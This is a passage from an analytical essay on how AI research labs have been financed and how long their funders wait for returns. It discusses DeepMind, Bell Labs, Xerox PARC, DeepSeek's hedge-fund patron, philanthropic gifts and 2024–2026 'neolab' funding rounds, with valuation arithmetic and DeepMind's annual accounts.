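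Vicarious raised about $250 million in total, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). That is ten times the budget Goertzel had asked for in 2010. By the end, Vicarious was selling robot systems that picked and packed goods in warehouses, a much more immediate business than building a general AI. In April 2022 it sold itself to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company. Most of the staff who moved went to Intrinsic, while a smaller group under the co-founder Dileep George joined DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*.

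Alphabet did not disclose what it paid for Vicarious in 2022, so we can't tell from the sale whether waiting was profitable. The venture firm DCVC, which first invested in 2014, would have needed about six times its money from the sale to earn 25% a year. Vicarious does show that private investors will keep funding an AI lab for a decade, at least if it can produce demonstrations and, later, a product. It is less clear whether the early backers chose to wait that long, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

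DeepMind's backers had a much easier time. In August 2010 its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at a San Francisco conference that Thiel funded, mainly because Hassabis wanted a minute alone with him. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind raised about £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Other investors joined in later rounds. When Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $600 million, Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, or £51 for each pound invested. An investor who wanted 25% a year would have needed only about £2.

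Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed the sale. Hodson reported that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, describes tighter finances. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a review of the book. Hassabis disliked fundraising, and Google could credibly promise enough compute. Both accounts could be true, since a lab can have enough money for this year's salaries and still doubt that investors will pay for much larger experiments later.

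Thiel's withdrawal looks a little like financing risk, because he didn't stop because of poor results. But he objected partly to the price, and Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind, while Facebook offered more than Google did. DeepMind could turn down the highest bid and choose the buyer it preferred, so it was in a far stronger position than the cornered companies in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model. The reviewer thought OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could have raised enough money, though with difficulty.

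DeepMind's early investors made their fortune before the company had built AGI or even a profitable product. They needed only a buyer who thought the prize was worth waiting longer for, and Google had enough income to wait. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) attributes DeepMind's freedom to do long-term research to Google's cash. In 2017, three years after the sale paid Thiel and the other early investors, DeepMind lost £282 million, and Google covered the loss.

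## The case that only a patron with its own income can wait

Google could cover DeepMind's losses because its advertising business earned far more than the lab cost, and because it had no deadline for repaying its own investors. Some people conclude that long-term research needs a patron with profits from another business, several ways to benefit from whatever the researchers discover, and no deadline for returning money. The usual examples are the American corporate labs Bell Labs and Xerox PARC.

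### Telephones and photocopiers

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs, including research, and make a reasonable profit. Callers therefore paid for Bell Labs through their phone bills, whether or not the researchers discovered anything that year.

AT&T made its own equipment as well as running the network, so it could use discoveries in many fields. Nelson argued in 1959 that companies with a wide range of products have the most reason to fund basic research. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and will be worth $50 million in one of ten industries, but nobody knows which. A company that works in one of those industries can expect $5 million and should turn the project down, while a company that works in four can expect $20 million and should fund it.

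AT&T also had no deadline for returning its investors' money, because shareholders who wanted it back could sell their shares on the stock exchange. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell Labs, wanted an electronic replacement for the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges. His researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly set the goal. A ten-year fund would have had to sell its stake before then.

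Other companies made much of the money from the transistor. AT&T began licensing it in 1952, and in a 1956 antitrust settlement it agreed to license its existing patents for free and to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. William Shockley left to start his own company in California, where he hired two of the future founders of Intel.

Xerox opened PARC in 1970 and paid for it with profits from photocopiers. By 1973 the lab had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Xerox didn't sell a commercial successor until 1981, at more than $16,000 each. Apple's engineers visited PARC in 1979, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984 for $2,495. Xerox did earn billions from PARC's laser printer, which suited its copier business and which it already knew how to sell, but it lost most of the value of the lab's other inventions.

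A patron needs to capture only enough of the value of its research to justify the cost, which can be much less than most of it. Bell Labs and PARC show that some patrons will wait for that return. They are weaker evidence that nobody else will. People also remember these two labs because they succeeded, and many other rich companies may have funded long research that came to nothing.

### Why large companies did less science

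Many large, profitable companies have cut back on funding science, which suggests that having its own income isn't enough to make a company patient. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) combined large American corporations' financial records with data on their scientific publications, patents and acquisitions from 1980 to 2006. They found that company scientists published less over time in a range of industries. They also estimated that the contribution of research to a company's value fell, while that of patents stayed about the same.

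Arora and colleagues thought that changes in publishing habits, such as greater secrecy, were unlikely to be the main reason companies published less research. Companies' patents kept citing scientific papers at the same rate, so science had not become less useful for inventing things. Across American business, research fell from about 30% of R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, and the rest went to product development.

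*Killing the Golden Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer businesses. This fits the case for patrons quite well, because foreign competition can reduce the profits that pay for research, and a company with fewer products has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. But these are correlations, and companies had another reason to cut back. Inventions became easier to buy from universities and startups, especially after a 1980 US law let universities own patents on government-funded research.

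AI since 2012 looks like an exception. After a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year, companies such as Google and Facebook hired leading academics and let them publish. These companies had large advertising profits and could use better AI in many products. The study's data stop in 2006, so they can't show whether the change lasted. Some of the new research also paid off quickly, because a slightly better system for choosing adverts can earn money within months. A company can therefore hire hundreds of AI scientists without being willing to wait ten years for results from any of them.

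### A hedge fund pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a clearer test because it depended on one patron for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. High-Flyer had already spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 AI chips, then 1 billion yuan on one with about 10,000.

Liang told 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he had bought the rest mainly because he was curious about what AI could do. High-Flyer therefore had much less commercial use for DeepSeek's research than AT&T had for the transistor. It funded the research because its owner wanted it done.

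Liang had also talked to venture capitalists. He told Yu that many needed an exit and wanted products as soon as possible, so it was hard to raise money for a lab that put research first. This is the most direct evidence so far that investors rejected an AI lab because they would have to wait too long for a return. But it is only Liang's account, and the investors may also have doubted that a hedge fund's new lab could compete with OpenAI.

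By July 2024 DeepSeek was selling access to its models at a small profit. In the translated interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that the company had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that money had never been the problem but the ban on exporting advanced chips to China was.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

In June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, and it raised a second, larger one that autumn.

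| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Company's value afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first round, more than any other backer, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The investors in the second round included telecoms companies, manufacturers and several venture firms, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

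High-Flyer could no longer easily cover DeepSeek's costs. It reportedly made about 5 billion yuan (roughly $740 million) a year, while a single training run for DeepSeek's V4 model cost more than $500 million, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026). DeepSeek's first funding round raised as much as High-Flyer would earn in ten years at that rate. A year of High-Flyer's profit would have paid for less than a fifth of Anthropic's research and training compute in 2025.

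DeepSeek also had trouble keeping its staff. Rivals offered its core researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million, and 虎嗅网 reported that DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme to compete with these offers. An outside funding round puts a price on a company's shares, which makes options more attractive. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) reports that Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and that the funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing it.

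Those remarks come from a long meeting in May 2026. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a transcript leaked in July and that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it was genuine. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. He also said a full turn to commercial work was still a long way off.

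Even DeepSeek, the AI lab that most resembled the old corporate labs, expected to need its own income. When an investor asked whether it could learn from an organisation like Bell Labs, Liang answered that Bell Labs didn't have to commercialise its work, but DeepSeek did, because it was a company and had to survive. He hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. According to the unofficial translation by The Low Down (2026), he thought that in the worst case, selling access to the existing models could support a listed company.

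The investors accepted terms that gave them little power to hurry Liang. They had to hold their shares for five years, and Liang had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% before the round, according to *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (慢放, 2026). In the first round, every outside investor except a state AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, without votes. Investors in the second round also got no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

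These terms are unusually generous to a founder, but they don't show that the investors would wait indefinitely. Five years is slightly less than the six or so that venture capitalists typically expect to wait for their money. According to 郑, DeepSeek has also hired a securities firm to prepare a stock-market listing, which would let investors sell their shares.

DeepSeek roughly doubled the second round during fundraising. Its reasons included the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and the risk that an AI bubble might burst, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Raising extra money while investors are willing protects a lab against a later shortage of funds, a risk that High-Flyer's income had not been large enough to remove.

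High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research when Liang found venture capitalists unwilling to. Venture firms invested once DeepSeek had well-known models and paying customers, although Liang still put research first. This supports a narrower claim than "only a patron can wait", because the patron seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when the lab cost little to run and had little to show investors.

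### What gifts can pay for

Philanthropists can be even more patient than a corporate parent, and their gifts paid for a good deal of early work on AI and its risks. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The institute divided about $7 million among 37 research projects, an average of about $190,000 each, enough to pay for one or two researchers for about a year.

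Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave much more. He founded the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, in 2014, and in 2018 he committed another $125 million over three years. That was a large sum for academic-style research, but it would have covered little more than one day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Donors struggle to keep up with such costs partly because they can spend each dollar only once, whereas an investor who puts $1 billion into a lab and later sells the stake for $5 billion can fund five more labs on the same scale. A foundation can make its money last by giving away only about 5% of its endowment each year. Paying for Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research and training compute in 2025 this way would have required an endowment of $82 billion, roughly the size of the Gates Foundation's.

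This helps explain why OpenAI, which began on donations, later turned to investors. The Allen Institute stayed a nonprofit but sought compute from sources other than philanthropy. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia agreed to provide a combined $152 million for its work on open AI models. Gifts can still support a lot of research that mostly needs people, such as mathematical theory or studies of how existing models behave.

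### When the patron has a bad year

A patron with its own income doesn't have to persuade new investors every two years, but its lab depends on how well another business is doing. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, lost its monopoly in 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke it up. The lab later passed to Lucent, an equipment maker that lost most of its value in the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. In 2008 Lucent's successor ended the lab's basic research in materials physics and semiconductors. None of this happened because the research had failed. Xerox lost much of its copier business to Japanese competitors and eventually gave away its own lab, PARC, in 2023.

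High-Flyer's income is less steady than a telephone monopoly's. It managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. By January 2025 it had suffered losses after regulatory crackdowns and managed about $8 billion, or less than 60 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2025). Its funds then returned 56.55% in 2025, 慢放 reported. High-Flyer kept paying for DeepSeek through this period, which is evidence of patience. But DeepSeek was much cheaper to run then than now, and another bad spell might have forced High-Flyer to cut DeepSeek's budget.

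Donors' fortunes can disappear faster. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, some of it to AI safety research. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants.

A patron's patience may also depend on one person. In July 2026 DeepSeek told some investors that it was suspending the second round, days before they expected to sign. Liang's frustration at the leak was part of the reason, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The round went ahead a few months later. Outside money now protects DeepSeek from a bad year at High-Flyer, but the investors have no votes, so they can't overrule Liang if he changes his mind.

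## What investors have paid for since 2024: labs with no product

Outside investors joined DeepSeek only after High-Flyer had paid for its early work. In the United States and Europe, however, investors have put billions of dollars since 2024 into startup labs with no product or revenue, often within months of their founding. People in the industry call these companies neolabs.

### Six labs

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its one stated goal is to build an AI that can do everything people can do without endangering them, and it planned not to sell weaker systems along the way. In September 2024, when it had ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Seven months later it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

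Nvidia bought a stake in SSI in July 2026 after a rare look at the lab's secret research. The companies didn't disclose the price, but 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports of $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within twelve months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). It still had no revenue at the time. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close, which would change the lab's original plan.

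The table compares SSI with five other labs.

| Lab | Started | Raised | Valuation | Backers include | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3 billion in two rounds, plus Nvidia's stake | $32 billion in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia | Nothing by July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion, plus a later Nvidia investment | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco | A tool for adapting models, then its first model in July 2026 |
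| AMI Labs | 2025 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | Cathay, Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung | Nothing by May 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google, a UK state fund | Nothing by May 2026 |
| Mirendil | 2026 | $1.2 billion in two rounds, plus Nvidia's investment | $5 billion (reported) | Kleiner Perkins, Andreessen Horowitz, Clearlake, Google | A research platform in private testing |
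| Discovery Loop | 2026 | $1.2 billion | about $10 billion (sought) | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet | Early results, to a few companies |

The total SSI has raised is uncertain. 智东西 also cites the data company PitchBook, which counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, so SSI may have raised money it never announced.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines before it had released anything. One investor reportedly called her presentation "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she couldn't answer questions about what she was building. The lab then took about a year and a half to release a model, which is quick for basic research.

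The aims of AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence sound more distant. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which works on world models. These systems learn to predict what will happen next in an environment, rather than which word comes next in a text. David Silver left DeepMind and co-founded Ineffable to build AI that learns by trial and error in simulations, hoping it will discover things people don't know.

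Mirendil, which aims to automate AI research, launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion that November. By then Mirendil (2026) had reported that one researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months. The work used less than $10 million of compute, under 1% of what the company has raised. The model came second of five in a test Mirendil ran itself, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). This is some evidence that a neolab's early experiments can be cheap enough for investors who pay in stages, but not that later ones will be.

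Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other Google veterans, according to Reuters (2026). It builds AI for problems in machine learning, science and engineering. By December it had 48 times the money Goertzel had asked for, and 43 staff, ten more than he budgeted for in 2010. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) expected a "lengthy" journey but set no date for a product.

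### Twelve labs, forty or 119

In a May 2026 article for GeekWire, Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, listed twelve labs that were each valued above $1 billion and had nothing on general sale. Together they had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of $127 billion. More than half, $16.2 billion, went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded and partly funded. The other eleven had raised about $13 billion.

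Two venture firms have published larger counts, and both firms invest in AI startups. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised over $40 billion. It backs several of them, including two on Etzioni's list, and it co-led Discovery Loop's round. Leonis Capital counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024. (Its backers include researchers and executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025).)

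The counts differ mainly because they include different companies. Etzioni left out any lab with a real product or a valuation below $1 billion. Radical includes any startup that was founded by researchers and pursues long-term technical breakthroughs. Leonis also includes Chinese makers of humanoid robots, makers of military systems, and companies with substantial sales, such as the French lab Mistral, which has annual revenue of about $400 million. Etzioni's list is therefore the best guide to what investors will pay for when there is no product, although one company dominates it.

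The money has also come in quickly. By Radical's figures, about $26 billion of the $40 billion arrived in the latest two quarters. Fundraising continued after Etzioni's count. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September, researchers who had built world models at DeepMind were in talks to raise up to $700 million for a lab called Emulate. Two months later, a lab founded by Stanford professors raised $110 million, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026).

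The founders come from a few places. Radical found more than 40 who had worked at DeepMind, more than had worked at the other three frontier labs combined. DeepMind alumni lead four of Etzioni's twelve labs, and OpenAI alumni lead two. Most of the others have founders from Stanford or Berkeley. According to Leonis, Chinese founders more often come straight from universities.

Etzioni concluded that investors are valuing labs on CVs rather than products. Investors also judge a new lab by how similar labs have turned out, as Goertzel's potential backers did. But they now compare it with OpenAI and Anthropic, which researchers also started without a product and which now have revenue in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Today's investors may be no better at judging the research than the people Goertzel approached.

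### What the winner would have to be worth

Etzioni estimated that if only one of the twelve labs succeeded, it would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion. He assumed that early investors want ten times their money, so he multiplied the labs' combined valuation of $127 billion by ten.

Etzioni's figure is right on his assumptions. Investors put in $30 billion, so a tenfold return would be $300 billion. But they own only part of each lab, and the founders and staff own most of the rest. If investors paid the latest valuation for all their shares, they own $30 billion of the labs' combined $127 billion value, or just under 24%. For that stake to be worth $300 billion, the labs together have to be worth about $1.27 trillion.

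The valuation needed would depend heavily on which lab succeeded, though. Investors put $16.2 billion into Prometheus at a valuation of $38 billion, so they own about 43% of it, and it would have to reach only $700 billion to pay for the whole group. They own about 17% of Thinking Machines, which would have to reach $1.8 trillion.

A tenfold return is also a lot to expect from twelve labs together. Early investors may want that from a single company, but venture firms tell their limited partners to expect about 3.5 times their money overall. On the other hand, the winner will almost certainly need more money, and each new round will dilute the present investors. The table shows both effects. The last column assumes that the winner raises three more rounds, each time issuing new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, and that the present investors buy none of them.

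| Return on the $30 billion | Investors must receive | Winner's value, no more dilution | Winner's value, three more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | $105 billion | $440 billion | $870 billion |
| 10 times | $300 billion | $1.27 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The cost of the remaining research matters most for labs that are already expensive. Leonis compared a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion, which still needs $15 billion before it can sell anything, with a lab valued at $1 billion that needs $300 million. If each ended up worth $100 billion, someone who invested at those valuations would make about 2.5 times their money on the expensive lab and about 87 times on the cheap one. To return ten times an investor's money, the expensive lab would have to be worth nearly $400 billion.

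Returns of this size do happen. Amazon's stake in Anthropic had grown about ninefold on paper by April 2026. But the investors also need the money fairly soon. A tenfold return amounts to 25% a year if it arrives in about ten years, but only 12% if it takes twenty.

### Money without milestones

Etzioni thought neolabs most resemble biotech companies, which also spend years on science before they have anything to sell. Fewer than one in ten drugs that have yet to enter human trials reach the market. Still, a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that together they created more than $100 billion for shareholders, even though over half failed.

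In Etzioni's account, though, neolab investors pay in one large round on the strength of the founders' CVs, whereas biotech investors release money in instalments as a drug passes particular tests. If he is right, neolab investors have given up much of the benefit of staged financing.

Thinking Machines, AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop each raised at least $1 billion in a single round, while SSI and Mirendil each raised a smaller sum first. Nvidia inspected SSI's research before investing, so at least one backer could judge the lab on more than Sutskever's reputation.

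An announced sum may also arrive in parts. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* reports that Lila, an AI science company, announced $235 million in September 2025 and closed the same round at $350 million a month later. A month is very little time for a scientific test, so the additional $115 million probably came from investors who joined late rather than from a payment that depended on results.

Etzioni seems right, however, that raising money in several rounds is not the same as passing scientific milestones. Leonis argues that biotech has a public sequence of trials, which any investor can use to work out how much risk is left. Neolabs have technical milestones too, but these differ from lab to lab and usually stay private. Investors look instead at who has joined, how much compute the lab has secured and how quickly its valuation has risen. Relying on the rise in valuation is circular, because it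 treats other investors' enthusiasm as evidence that the enthusiasm is justified.

Revenue doesn't fully explain valuations either. Only 16 of the 119 labs disclose any. Of those, Mistral and the robotics company Skild both have $14 billion valuations, although Mistral has about $400 million in revenue and Skild has $30 million.

Mirendil's valuation rose before the company had published any results. In September 2026 it was in talks at a valuation of $5 billion, up from about $1 billion in June, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Mirendil published its first results in the three weeks before it announced the round in November. Investors may have seen them earlier, but nobody outside could have checked at the time whether they justified the higher valuation.

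Neolabs have raised billions without a measure of progress that investors generally accept. This is a problem for the idea that long-term research attracts private money only when it has something like the surrogate endpoints in cancer trials. Perhaps investors are relying on the success of OpenAI and Anthropic instead for now. If so, all neolabs depend on that success for funding, and a few prominent failures could make it harder for every lab to raise money, including those whose research is going well.

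New labs also raise so much so early to recruit senior researchers, who may have offers of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars from elsewhere. Leonis argues that a high valuation makes a lab's shares attractive enough to compete with those offers.

### What happens to a lab that stalls

Three earlier AI labs gave up much of their independence in 2024 without a formal sale. Inflection AI had raised $1.5 billion, largely on the reputations of its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman, also a co-founder of DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman. Microsoft hired most of the team and licensed the technology, leaving a company that Etzioni called a shell. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

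None of the three companies published a full account of what its investors recovered. According to press reports at the time, Inflection's investors made a modest profit and Adept's roughly got their money back. Character.AI's investors did best, reportedly receiving about 2.5 times what their shares had been worth in the previous round, from a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion. All three returns were far below the tenfold gain investors hoped for, but much better than a total loss.

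Leonis thinks such deals limit investors' losses, because a large company may want a good team even if its research has failed. Investors also usually have the right to be repaid first, which limits their losses further. Suppose investors put $1.1 billion into a lab for 22% of its shares, and the lab later sells for $1.5 billion. Their shares alone would entitle them to about $330 million. If they are repaid first, they get back their $1.1 billion, and the founders and staff share the remaining $400 million.

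This floor may not hold for the newer labs. Radical warns that some of these deals limit what investors receive, since the buyer hires the people rather than buying the company. Regulators are looking at such deals more closely, and most of the big cloud companies already have a partner lab. Investors have also put more money into the newer labs. A deal the size of Character.AI's would repay what they put into Ineffable, but only about a sixth of what they put into Prometheus. If many labs stalled at once, they would compete for the same few buyers.

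Thinking Machines has already had trouble raising money at a higher valuation, despite having a famous founder and a very busy funding market. In late 2025 it reportedly sought a valuation of $50 billion, about four times the previous one, and didn't complete the round. Nvidia still invested in the company in March 2026.

### Patience or a quick resale?

Leonis sorted its 119 labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly they could sell the results.

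| | Quick to sell | Slow to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive to test | 24 labs, 30% of the money | 60 labs, 60% of the money |
| Cheap to test | 26 labs, 8% of the money | 9 labs, 2% of the money |

The largest share of the money, about $57 billion, went to labs doing expensive, slow work, including superintelligence, world models and general-purpose robots. Labs with ideas that are cheap to test and quick to sell, which venture funds have traditionally preferred, received only 8%. This is the best evidence so far that private investors will fund long-horizon research.

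But much of that money comes from outside ordinary venture funds. Etzioni noticed that the rounds on his list were too large to fill without banks, asset managers, state funds and Bezos. Nvidia, which sells chips to many of these labs, invested in nine of his twelve and in 34 of Leonis's 119. Bezos and the state funds look much like patrons, since nobody can make them return the money within ten years. The recent wave therefore supports the view that a large prize attracts investors, and gives some support to the view that the slowest work needs a patron.

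The classification also reflects Leonis's judgement of how long the work will take, and the investors may disagree. SSI's price shows roughly what investors would have to believe. Suppose someone bought shares at the $32 billion valuation, gave SSI a one-in-ten chance of success and wanted a return of 25% a year.

| Success arrives in | SSI must then be worth |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $980 billion |
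| 10 years | $3 trillion |
| 20 years | $28 trillion |

These figures ignore dilution, which would raise them, and are too high in that some of the 25% already covers the risk of failure. But both corrections are small compared with the difference between waiting five years and waiting twenty. An investor who paid this price and requires 25% a year probably expects success within about ten years. One who would accept 10% a year could wait twenty years for a company worth about $2.2 trillion. The same purchase could therefore be a long-term investment in distant research or a bet that superintelligence is close.

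An investor who plans to resell shares in a lab doesn't need a view on superintelligence. If SSI's reported valuations include the new money, the $1 billion invested in September 2024 was worth about $6 billion seven months later. On the same assumption, Mirendil's first investors quadrupled their money in five months. These gains are only on paper until someone buys the shares. Kleiner Perkins co-led both of Mirendil's rounds, so an existing shareholder helped set the higher price, but Clearlake, which co-led the second round, had not co-led the first.

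Some investors say openly that they want an early sale. *The AI Neolab Wild West*, by NEA, a venture firm that backs the neolab World Labs, argues that large companies will pay high prices for AI technology they can't build fast enough themselves. In its view, these companies are buying specific capabilities rather than general intelligence. A neolab could meet that demand with a useful product long before its larger research programme succeeded.

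Even labs with distant aims have moved quickly towards customers. Mirendil had a platform in private testing within about five months of its launch, and Discovery Loop was sharing results with companies within four months of its founding. Neither has to give up long-term research, and income from customers might help pay for it, but their investors have not yet had to choose between the research and the income.

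SSI has gone the longest without a product, but it is only two and a half years old. Investors usually expect to wait about six years for a return, so its first investors would not expect one until around 2030.

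## Whether corporate parents stayed patient: DeepMind at Google and FAIR at Meta

It is too early to tell how long the neolabs' backers will wait, but two older labs have had wealthy corporate parents for more than a decade. Facebook, now Meta, announced its AI research lab FAIR in December 2013, and Google bought DeepMind a month later. If companies that fund research from their own income will wait as long as the research takes, these two labs should have kept their freedom to do long-term work.

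### What Google promised

DeepMind still had cash when it sold itself to Google. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he knew at the time that he was in some ways selling too cheaply, but he cared more about reaching AGI sooner, and Google had the compute to help. He now runs Google's AI work, so he has reason to describe the sale favorably, but DeepMind did turn down a higher offer from Facebook, which fits his account.

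Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind would remain a separate organisation, with access to Google's money and computers. According to a person Hodson described as familiar with the deal, the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever built AGI, an ethics board would control the core technology. Another source said all three founders sat on this board. Neither company published the board's membership, and DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

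The agreement's main protection covered a technology that didn't exist yet, and Google soon took over some of DeepMind's other work. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that year that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts or services. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move without the hospital's consent, but several employees were angry and planned to leave.

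Even so, Hodson found in 2019 that Google had interfered little with DeepMind's main research. Alphabet was less patient with some other projects. It paused Google Fiber, its attempt to become an internet provider, once it was clear the investment would take decades to pay off.

### What Google paid

DeepMind is a British company, so it has to file accounts every year. The table gives its main figures in millions of pounds. The figures for 2016 to 2020 come from press reports of the accounts, and the rest come from the accounts themselves.

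| Year | Revenue, nearly all from Alphabet | Staff costs | Profit or loss after tax | Loans and dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 105 | −124 | |
| 2017 | 54 | 200 | −302 | |
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | −470 | |
| 2019 | 266 | 468 | −477 | Google waived a loan of about 1,100 |
| 2020 | 826 | about 470 | 44 | |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 969 | 102 | |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 595 | 61 | |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 826 | 113 | DeepMind paid its parent 175 |
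| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,012 | 174 | |

DeepMind lost almost £1.4 billion between 2016 and 2019, which was a lot for a research lab but not for Alphabet. Its 2016 loss was less than 1% of its parent's profit, by the figures in Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Most of the money went on staff. Staff costs rose from £44 million in 2015 to nine times that in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*.

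Google initially covered much of DeepMind's funding gap with loans. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports that Google's Irish unit later waived repayment of £1.1 billion, including interest. A venture fund would have had to explain such a large loss to its limited partners.

Press reports put DeepMind's 2017 loss at either £282 million or £302 million. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* gives a pre-tax loss of £281.9 million, on revenue of £54.4 million and expenses of £333.8 million, including £200 million for staff. The higher figure is probably the loss after tax. DeepMind's loss was also larger after tax in 2019, when it lost £460.9 million before tax, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*.

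DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, after its revenue tripled in a year, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) explains that the company works for other parts of Alphabet and charges them its costs plus a margin. The profit therefore did not come from a new market for its research. If DeepMind spent another £100 million on research, its revenue would rise by more than £100 million and its reported profit would increase.

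DeepMind's profits since 2020 are very weak evidence about whether its research makes money. In 2024 its revenue fell by £202 million, but its profit rose because Alphabet's fee exceeded DeepMind's expenses by 19%, up from 10% the year before. The £175 million dividend reported in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) also consisted largely of money that Alphabet had paid DeepMind.

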